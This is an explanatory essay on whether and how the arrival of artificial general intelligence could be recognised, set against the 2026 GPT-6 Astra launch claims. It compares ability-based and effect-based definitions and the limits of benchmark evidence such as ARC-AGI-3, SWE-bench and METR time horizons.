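# How artificial general intelligence could be recognised: benchmarks, deployment and organisational change

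## What is claimed when AGI is said to have arrived

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. The word "general" distinguishes it from machines that excel at only one thing, such as a pocket calculator, which outdoes anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else. In the 1990s, when AI research was at a low point, a small group of researchers adopted the term for the old ambition of building machines that think. Its meaning has shifted since, Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026). By some of the older definitions AI systems reached AGI several years ago, while by others they still lack essential faculties. No authority sets the definition, and no test is generally accepted. The term has nonetheless guided trillions of dollars of investment, by Musser's account, and has even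 appeared in a commercial contract, so it can matter a good deal whether an announcement of AGI is true.

### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations. Greg Brockman, the company's president and co-founder, told reporters at a briefing that the model was a "generational leap" and that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He is more tentative in a longer quotation in Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, where he guessed that when people ask in a couple of years when AGI was created, the answer will be around the time he was speaking, and possibly with this model.

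Brockman qualified his claim further when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences (an earlier agreement with Microsoft had attached some to it) and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes that exchange from Frederic Lardinois's report for The New Stack and concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, quotes a firmer statement by Brockman from the Washington Post, "I think we're there", though he also invited readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out, so the public claim was one senior executive's opinion.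 Only days earlier, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly dismissed AGI as "a very poorly defined term".

The fullest version of that opinion is in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. Brockman recalls reading Alan Turing's 1950 paper and admires Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test that someone could run, but he offers no such test for AGI. He says OpenAI once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He comes closest to a criterion when he describes a system that can learn from its user and adapt to what the user needs, by whatever technical means. He also says that the previous model, Astra or the next one will cross "most people's AGI threshold". This is a forecast about opinion, which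 would come true even if most people changed their minds for bad reasons.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the supplier of the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, made the claim more bluntly. He posted "AGI has arrived" on X on 6 September, as Revell (2026) reported two days later in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'* reports that he cited the pace of progress across OpenAI's models over four years and the hardware involved, with more than 100,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell systems for Astra's training and another 400,000 processors to come. A count of chips is poor evidence of what a model can do, because it measures what went into the model.

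This was Huang's second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* compares it with the first, in March, when he pointed to the success of OpenClaw, a popular AI agent (software that carries out a series of actions on its own). He said then that an AI could run a $1 billion company, but not Nvidia. This standard is loose, because a single lucrative venture might satisfy it even though the system behind that venture could be useless for most jobs.

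Between the two declarations, Huang had dismissed the question. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, an analyst asked how AGI would affect demand for chips. Huang replied that "for many tasks" one could say AGI was already here, and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". He said it mattered more to the industry that AI did useful work and generated profitable tokens (the units of text that a model processes and that suppliers bill for), and that more computing power would generate more of them. Eleven days later he announced the milestone. On the earnings call he had also discussed Nvidia's investments in OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, so he was praising a customer in which his company holds a stake. That stake is a reason to want evidence that does not rest on his word, though it doesn't make him wrong.

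AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from a body that represents researchers in the field, observes that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The society compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing, and noted that nobody had directly evaluated the model on several of the proposed dimensions. It also noted that it can be unclear which model's abilities are at issue. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra only helped to formalise and check it. Talk of what "these models" can do easily confuses the two, so claims about Astra need evidence specific to that model.

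Press reports of Altman's later speeches record strong statements about AI's abilities, but neither a new claim of AGI nor a retraction. Daily Sabah's *AI models smarter than brightest scientists* reported that on 2 November he told an energy conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now "mostly smarter" than the smartest scientists and could do "a lot of parts" of white-collar jobs. Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026) reported that at an Amazon conference a month later he predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. The remark about white-collar work is more modest than this prediction, and more informative. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and a system that does many parts of many jobs does not obviously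 meet that definition.

### From ability to economic effect

Brockman gave reasons for speaking of an AGI era. Ekonomist's *Yeni modeli Astra’yı duyurdu*, a Turkish report that relays The Guardian, has him saying that models now solve mathematical problems that had stood for a hundred years, and that people can use them to speed up the economy. Solving such problems is an ability. A faster economy would be an effect of that ability, and would come only after someone built a product that uses it, people took up the product, and organisations adjusted how they work.

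Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, drew this chain in slides for the World Bank. *AI as Normal Technology* divides it into four stages, each with its own measuring instrument. The last stage includes both the adjustment of organisations and the change in output. The first three columns below follow Narayanan's diagram.

| Stage | Example | Instrument | What a good reading leaves open |
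|---|---|---|---|
| Methods and capabilities | Large language models | Benchmarks | Whether any product built on the model helps its users |
| Products and applications | A code editor with AI built in | Uplift studies | Whether people outside the study will use it, and for what |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Whether the use changes how much gets done |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each person | Economic indicators | Which of many causes produced the change |

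A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. An uplift study is a controlled study that compares the results of people who work with the product and people who work without it. Surveys ask people or firms whether they use AI and how much. Economic indicators measure output, wages and productivity. The diagram has no separate instrument for what happens inside a firm while it reorganises, but any result appears in the economic indicators.

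Deployment, which belongs to the middle of the chain, is the use of a system for real work, with real users and consequences. Diffusion, which belongs to the end, is the spread of a technology through firms and households, including the learning and adjustment this takes. A company can deploy a model in an afternoon, but Narayanan expects the diffusion of AI to take decades.

His example of the first gap, between model and product, is the bar exam, which AI can pass, although lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Brockman describes the same gap from the supplier's side in the Stratechery interview. He says that for two years a model could help only with software for which somebody had written a special connector. It could not use programs that lacked an interface for other software, however well it might have handled the work. He believes Astra's skill at operating a computer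 through the screen removes most of that obstacle. Companies will still need guardrails, oversight and a record of what the agents did.

Adoption can surprise even the people who know a model best. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 around August 2022, but it launched ChatGPT that November on the weaker GPT-3.5. Before the launch, it had been paying about 200 testers to use the product. Brockman calls the demand that followed his "prediction error", because he had expected that kind of success from GPT-4. Adoption can therefore grow faster or slower than ability, and a large number of users does not show that they are using the newest model's abilities. Brockman grants that people who use chat instead of a search engine may gain little from a more intelligent model.

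Widespread adoption of AI can add little to output, as in figures that Narayanan cites from before Astra. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and the estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The gain divided by the share of hours is a quarter at both ends of the range, so the estimate apparently assumes that AI makes an hour of work 25% more productive. Even if AI had doubled output in those hours, the gain would have been at most 3.5%, because it assisted so little of the working week. Realised capability, the part of a system's ability that shows up as useful output in an actual organisation, was therefore small in those figures, whatever the models of the day could do.

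Narayanan argues that slow adoption also slows the growth of ability, because AI has largely exhausted what it can learn from the internet and must now learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Brockman made a similar point in an April interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, saying that OpenAI was moving out of "testing on benchmarks" because it needed feedback from real use to develop the technology further.

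### When each stage can be read

Some kinds of evidence are available sooner than others. Benchmark scores for Astra were public on the day of its release. It scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, but only 62.7% under the standard test conditions. An uplift study requires a product and enough people working with it, and a survey requires adoption. Economic statistics come last. By the time they could register Astra, firms will also have been using its successors and competitors, so no figure will isolate Astra's effect.

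Early evidence, such as benchmark scores, is weak evidence about economic effects, because a high score is compatible with a large change in the economy, a small one or none. Later measures, such as productivity figures, bear directly on effects but are of little use to someone who has to decide now whether to hire, invest or regulate. They are also ambiguous about ability, since productivity could stay flat either because the models were poor or because they were excellent but hardly used.

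How to judge the September claims depends on which stage "AGI" refers to. If it refers to the first, Astra's test results are the right sort of evidence, and it doesn't matter that few firms had changed anything yet. If it refers to the last, nobody, including Brockman, could have known on 3 September that AGI had arrived. Huang's statements refer to different stages. In March he spoke of an AI running a company, in August of useful work and profit, and in September of progress in models and the hardware that trained them. Evidence for one of these does little to support the others.

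Narayanan lists obstacles throughout the chain that can make a later stage lag behind an earlier one. They include the difference between doing a task once and doing it reliably, the time people need to learn a tool, and the need to change organisations, laws and norms. Unreliability is a defect of the system that reorganising the office will not fix, although checks may limit its effects. The other obstacles lie with people and institutions, and the same model should become more useful as they adjust. His example of radiology shows how hard it can be to tell which kind of obstacle is responsible. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because machines would do better within five years. Official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan knows of no identified ability in which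 radiologists outperform AI that would explain this, and he suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks.

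## Deciding whether AGI means an ability or an effect

Suppose a system read medical scans as well as any radiologist, but no hospital employed fewer radiologists as a result. Whether this system would count towards AGI depends on how AGI is defined. Ability definitions concern what a system can do, whether or not anyone uses it, while effect definitions concern what happens in the world, such as work replaced, profit earned or growth achieved. Researchers have published definitions of both kinds, and some mix the two.

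### Two definitions by ability

*Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), reviews nine earlier definitions and proposes a grid instead of a single threshold. It rates a system on performance (how well it does a task compared with people) and generality (how wide a range of tasks it does that well).

Performance has five levels. An Emerging system performs as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. A Competent one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everybody. From Competent upwards, systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Generality has two values, narrow and general. AlphaFold, which predicts the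 shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. A general system must handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.

A general system's level is the one it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its competitors as Emerging AGI, because they were Competent at short essays and simple code but not at mathematics or factual accuracy. They thought that Competent AGI was closest to what many earlier writers meant by AGI, and that OpenAI's definition better fit Exceptional AGI, two levels higher. So two people could agree on every test result for Astra and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

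The grid can't yet be used as a test because Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks make a system general or what share of them it must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but below 100%. Showing that a system has not reached a level is easier, because testers need only find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The grid's division of systems into only narrow and general has also drawn criticism. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes five levels of breadth instead.

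*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the versatility and proficiency of its thinking. Its list of what to test comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. One standard version lists 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones and formed ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10%, divided among narrower abilities, and a total of 100% signifies AGI.

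| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out what another person is likely to know | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Add a number to a short list, then reverse the list | 2% | 4% |
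| Long-term memory storage | Recall what a user discussed yesterday | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Answer a question about Napoleon without inventing a campaign | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | Find the path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues shows no model later than GPT-5, which came out a year before Astra, so neither total supports or refutes a claim about Astra.

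GPT-5's score of zero for long-term memory storage is relevant to Brockman's own rough criterion, a system that learns from its user, though he did not mind how it learned. Developers can give a model a very long text to work from or let it search a file of notes, but Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that hide a missing faculty. Morris and colleagues hold that only the result matters. A model that remembers a client's preferences by looking them up might therefore satisfy one ability definition but not another.

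Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the single total: a system could score 90% with a zero for memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia that severely limited its use. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) traces the problem to the arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for the absence of another. With a geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten domain scores multiplied together), GPT-5's one zero would reduce its total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with fixing the ten domains in advance, so that nobody can drop an awkward one after seeing the results, but asks for disclosure of the remaining discretionary choices, such as the weights and the adaptation of human tests to machines.

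Ability definitions also need a group of people to compare AI with, and they differ on which group. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a later Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), says that existing efforts lack robust comparisons with people. It proposes giving an AI and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education the same tasks under the same conditions, then placing the AI within the range of the adults' results on each of ten mental faculties. The choice of sample matters most for learned skills. Few adults can program, so a system might easily beat the median adult at programming and still fall below the median programmer, who is the relevant comparison in the grid of Morris and colleagues.

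### Transformative AI and the OpenAI charter

Holden Karnofsky needed a definition to help decide which future developments in AI the charitable funder Open Philanthropy should care about. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) used the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* uses AGI to refer to capabilities and transformative AI to refer to effects on human well-being, through channels such as the economy and state power.

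The effect in question is a change comparable to the industrial revolution. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being through recorded history, and the change after the industrial revolution was far larger than those caused by the Black Death and both world wars. The comparison is still vague. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what a comparable change would be. A threshold for economic growth, such as 10% a year, would be more definite.

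Muehlhauser also explains that the impact need not have arrived yet. Developments in AI might make it nearly inevitable, just as the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come. A system could then be transformative on the day of its release without anyone being able to confirm it.

Because the short definition left much to judgment, Karnofsky added a detailed one, which a system can meet in any of three ways. The first is to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that later drives such a transition. The second is for technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself. The third is mostly about ability. The system must be able to perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time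 jobs worldwide or accounted for more than half of world wages. Karnofsky considered it likely, but not certain, that a system meeting the detailed definition would also meet the short one.

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which can describe either an ability or an effect. An AI could count as outperforming accountants if it would do better than they do once given the work, or only when it actually does the work better. Morris and colleagues praise the charter for a definition that doesn't depend on how a system works inside, but they object that a system has to be in use before it produces any economic value.

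The phrase "most economically valuable work" is also loose, since it might mean most jobs, most hours or most wages. Which work is valuable also changes. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor point out that automating a task lowers its cost and hence its value, and that people then move to tasks machines can't yet do. If "most" refers to whatever is valuable at the time, the tasks that make up half of today's work could, once automated, account for much less than half of the value ten years later. Karnofsky avoided this difficulty by tying his jobs test to the economy of 2016. OpenAI has not made the charter's wording more exact in its public statements, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published that year give AGI less weight than the charter did.

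### The argument over deployment

Morris and colleagues argue that a system is AGI if it demonstrably can perform the required tasks at the required level, even if nobody has deployed it. If labour is the criterion, they prefer to ask whether AI could replace a certain amount of it rather than whether it has, because law, social attitudes, ethics and safety can all keep a technically capable system out of use. Price can too, although they do not list it. Defining AGI by potential also lets evaluators test dangerous skills in a sealed environment. If the definition required deployment, someone would have to release a hazardous system to find out whether it was AGI.

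Narayanan and Kapoor answer that outperforming people at their jobs is a fact about the world rather than a property of an AI system. It depends at least as much on the products that others build around the system, and on how far institutions choose to rely on it, as on the system itself. They therefore consider it a category error to ask whether an AI in a laboratory outperforms people at work. They point out that part of a medical researcher's job is to run experiments on people, which society will not, and should not, let an AI do on a large scale by itself. No matter how capable the system is, it cannot do the whole job. They expect milder obstacles of the same sort in nearly every job.

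They also argue that real work is too messy to imitate convincingly in a test, so until AI has spread widely we won't know whether a system could automate the work even in theory. They reject the familiar substitute, a definition based on benchmark scores, because developers can improve the scores without making anything more useful. They also reject definitions based on inner workings, such as whether a system truly understands, because nobody can observe the workings reliably.

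They prefer to define AGI by its effects, but admit that this gives no advance warning, because the effects appear only as AI spreads, which they expect to take decades. They conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect, and that a company's announcement of AGI gives businesses and governments no reason to change their plans.

The medical example is weaker than it seems. A surgeon who loses her licence still has the skill to operate but no longer has permission. Law and custom treat skill and permission separately for people, and there is no obvious reason to merge them for machines. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that ability always depends on circumstances. An accountant who cannot see a firm's books can't audit them, for example. Saying that a system "could" do a job therefore means little without specifying the tools, data, authority and human help it would have. Morris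 and colleagues come close to accepting this when they discuss DALL-E 2, an image generator. They rate it Expert but think it may have been only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the instructions that produced its best work. They want tests to reflect performance in deployment more than ideal performance.

The claim that AGI can be recognised only in hindsight is too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves advise companies to run careful experiments before automating an important process, which makes sense only if a limited trial can reveal something before the whole economy has adopted the technology. For example, a few accounting firms could let an AI close the books for a year. This would not show how well it would do in nursing or law, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the gap between general ability and practical usefulness varies greatly from one field to another.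 An assessor therefore needs trials in many fields, and no company has those results in the week of a launch. That is a good reason to doubt an early announcement of AGI.

### Three difficult cases

Three imaginary systems show where the definitions differ. The column for the charter treats its definition of AGI as describing an effect. Treating it as describing an ability would give mostly the same results as the definition from Morris and colleagues.

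| System | Morris and colleagues | Karnofsky's jobs test | OpenAI's charter, as an effect | Transformative AI, short definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but banned | AGI | Passes | Not AGI | Not while the ban holds |
| Mediocre but in use everywhere | Emerging AGI at most | Fails | Not AGI, unless being cheaper counts as outperforming | Yes, if the change is large enough |
| Capable but dearer than a person | AGI | Fails | Not AGI while employers prefer people | Only if a few costly uses change the world |

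A banned system is the strongest case for defining AGI as an ability. If a legislature banned the use of any AGI and defined AGI by its effects, the ban would stop applying as soon as everyone obeyed it, because a system that nobody uses has no effects. If the legislature repealed the law, or a thief copied the system, its effects could begin within days although the system had not changed, so a regulator needs to know about the system beforehand. A finance minister estimating next year's wages, however, can reasonably ignore a system that nobody is allowed to use.

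The mediocre system could cause a false positive, where a test indicates AGI when there is none. Hendrycks and colleagues argue against measuring AGI by money, noting that the iPhone generated billions without being generally intelligent. The same objection applies to the $100 billion profit criterion that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. An office assistant that often makes mistakes could still be worth buying at a very low price, and might spread to every desk.

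Karnofsky deliberately wrote his definition to include AI that lacks many human abilities but changes the world through a few strong ones, because a funder should care about such AI too. Including it is a mistake only when somebody treats the size of the change as proof that the system is general.

Cost is harder to classify as part of an ability or an effect. Suppose a person does a job for $50 an hour and an AI does it equally well for $200. Few employers would switch to the AI. If cheaper chips then cut its price to $20, many would, and under an effect definition the system might become AGI even though its abilities had not changed. That seems wrong as an account of its intelligence, but a pure ability definition leaves out the price, which any employer would ask about first. Hendrycks and colleagues give the economic idea its own name, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost all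 tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Karnofsky includes the price in his jobs test. His approach is practical because an evaluator can measure a system's cost per task before anyone adopts it, whereas most effects can be measured only after adoption. Claims about ability are far more useful when reported with the price.

### Deployment as definition and as evidence

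People who argue about deployment often confuse two claims. One is that deployment defines AGI, so a system nobody uses cannot be AGI. The other is that deployment is evidence of AGI, because real work reveals what a system can do. Someone can reject the first and accept the second, as Burnell and colleagues do in effect. They describe AGI in terms of mental abilities, which help to explain why a system fails. But they insist that tests of those abilities cannot replace trials of the system in the work a customer wants it for. Those trials help to predict its economic impact.

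A system that does whole jobs unaided for months, in many firms, on tasks its developer never saw, very probably has the ability. Popularity alone is much weaker evidence, since a mediocre office assistant could be popular too. If a system is not in use, that is only weak evidence against its having the ability, because the reason may be law, price or caution.

The weight of an observation as evidence that a system lacks an ability depends on how much more likely the observation is if the system lacks the ability than if it has it. Under a ban, non-use is certain in both cases, so it is not evidence either way. Suppose instead that the system is legal, cheap and easy to obtain, and that 90% of firms trying an incapable system would give it up, against 30% of firms trying a capable one, because some firms would fail to adapt their work to it (these figures are invented). When one firm gives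 the system up, the odds that it is incapable triple, so an observer who began at 50% should move to 75%. This result depends on how often firms give up a capable system. If they did so 80% of the time instead of 30%, the same observation would move the observer only to about 53%.

We also cannot safely infer an effect from an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their score does not directly predict automation or the spread of AI through the economy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that generality is not enough to change society, because a technology must also keep improving, reach most of the economy and lead to complementary innovations.

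## What benchmark results can and cannot show

Anyone who defines AGI as an ability will look first at benchmark scores. They are available early, other testers can reproduce them, and a run costs far less than a year's trial in an accounting firm. Regulation and customer caution cannot explain a low score, since neither prevents a test. However, a score shows only how one set-up performed on one collection of tasks under one scoring rule, not whether it can do most of the intellectual work that people do.

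To judge how much a benchmark score shows, a reader needs to know what the tasks sample, which people provided the human baseline, how the scoring treats partial success, whether the model's training data included the answers, and how many of the tasks are faulty. The reader also needs to know about the harness, the software that feeds the model the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions during a test. In Astra's best-known result, changing the harness shifted the score by 37 points.

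### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must find out by experiment what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. The games rely only on basic notions such as objects and space, so factual knowledge helps little. They test exploration, goal-setting, planning and the ability to model how an environment works, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That spring, the top models scored below 1%, although they easily passed older tests that depend more on knowledge, as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported.

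The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles. For each level of each game, ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed it, so the baseline describes successful players rather than typical ones. ARC Prize also states that humans can solve every game, but this doesn't mean that one person would solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but others can check the estimate against the logs.

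A player who takes many more actions than the human baseline gets less credit for a level, and one who finishes only some of a game's levels still gets some credit for the game. Astra's score of 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it solved.

ARC Prize tested Astra in two harnesses and at six settings of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
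|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they keep. Astra reasons privately before each move. The standard harness discards this reasoning and carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the game record when it grows too long.

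OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. The model had to work out the game again for each action because it could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record instead of dropping old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

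Astra's scores fit this explanation. Reasoning effort hardly affected its scores in the adapter, and even with effort set to "none" it scored far higher there than at maximum effort in the standard harness. More reasoning about each move did not make up for losing information about earlier moves. At the "none" setting there was presumably little private reasoning to preserve, so the adapter's handling of a long record may explain much of the gap.

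Scores from the standard harness are better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% that spread widely after the launch, including in TNW's own coverage. Those scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

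The adapter is more informative for judging what a customer could get Astra to do, because it uses documented features that any developer can switch on. It is also arguably a fairer comparison with people, who don't forget their plans after every move. In *Do we already have AGI?*, written before Astra, Todd argues that building the right software around a model is a large part of the challenge, and that there is no AGI until somebody has built it, even if the software is all the model lacks. OpenAI has built such software for these games.

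But a good harness can also raise other models' scores to nearly 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that an open-source harness raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.16% to 99.95%. That figure comes from the harness's own developers, but TNW reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If these results hold up, anyone who takes Astra's 99.9% as proof that it is AGI would also have to call Opus 5 AGI, although Strands Agents itself describes Opus 5 as the weaker model.

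A system may do well without being a leading commercial model. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56% with open-source software that runs offline. The competition's conditions may differ from those of Astra's test, so the two scores can't be used to rank the systems. Still, software written to win a puzzle-game contest is unlikely to be AGI.

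When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that saturation would not prove AGI. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it can no longer separate the best systems. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a narrow part of that ability. In each game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the goal is fixed. Most office work has neither property. For example, a client may change her mind halfway through, or not know what she wants until she sees a draft.

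Semafor reported in the spring that François Chollet, the researcher behind the benchmark, said rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI. This was a weaker claim than the article's headline, which described a test that would warn when AGI arrives. By Chollet's standard, Astra's result is important. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even at games that both could solve, but Astra, in the adapter, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. That is hard to reconcile with the view that such models only repeat what they have seen.

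### Leaked answers, faulty tasks and revised scores

ARC Prize does not publish the games behind Astra's scores, which makes it harder for a developer to train on them. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard test of programming, has no such protection because its 500 problems are real bugs from public software projects, and the projects' fixes are public too. The model writes a fix, and automated tests check whether it works.

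An OpenAI audit of this benchmark, published in February 2026, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests are probably less common among the other 362 problems, since models usually solved those.

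Coding benchmark scores can be too low because tests are flawed, or too high because answers have leaked. These errors don't simply cancel out, because when a test accepts only one of several correct solutions, a model that remembers the published correction has an advantage over one that works out its own. Once a model has solved most of the sound problems, those that remain are mostly flawed, so a further rise in its score may reflect better memory rather than better programming. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

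Published figures can also change after a launch. According to TNW, Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of Astra and found five altered metrics. The model's hallucination rate (how often it makes up facts) went from 4.2% to 2% and back within a short time. A competitor's mathematics score fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. They also found that OpenAI's documentation did not give the number of items in its hallucination test. Without that number, a reader can't tell whether a two-point difference is meaningful, because in a test of 50 items it would amount to one answer.

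Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which supplies data for AI, gave a more innocent explanation. He said scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, the harness and the grading are still changing. He wants companies to say what changed whenever they revise a score. Even if he is right, a score that changes this easily deserves less weight than one from an outside tester who publishes every run.

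Outside testers can disagree about how much a model has improved because they use different tasks, and a model can improve greatly on one set without raising its average score on another. ARC Prize found a large improvement in Astra, but Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many tests into one index, gave it 61 points, the same as the model it replaced. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks, so the old score does not show where Astra ranks now.

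### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks report a percentage, which means little to someone who doesn't know the tasks. METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems, wanted a unit that anyone could understand. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. They estimated how each model's chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

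A horizon of two hours means that the model has an even chance of completing a task from this collection that takes a skilled person two hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for two hours, or that it can do everything a person does in two hours. The tasks are mostly in software, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share the chart often treat it as a sign that AI will soon replace a large proportion of office workers.

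The horizon becomes much shorter if the model has to be more reliable. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, according to figures from METR's report cited in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). One reason is that a long task offers more chances to go wrong. METR explains in its post *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step.

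If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of a task, and half of all attempts had failed by 137 minutes, a fifth would have failed by 137 × log₂(1/0.8), or about 44 minutes. GPT-5's actual 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, was shorter than that, probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty and the model fails some short ones.

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human divides a model's odds of success by a constant. For GPT-5, the two horizons imply a constant of about 1.8. Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. This extrapolation is too rough to take literally, but it shows why a model with a long 50% horizon may still be unfit for work in which errors are serious and hard to spot.

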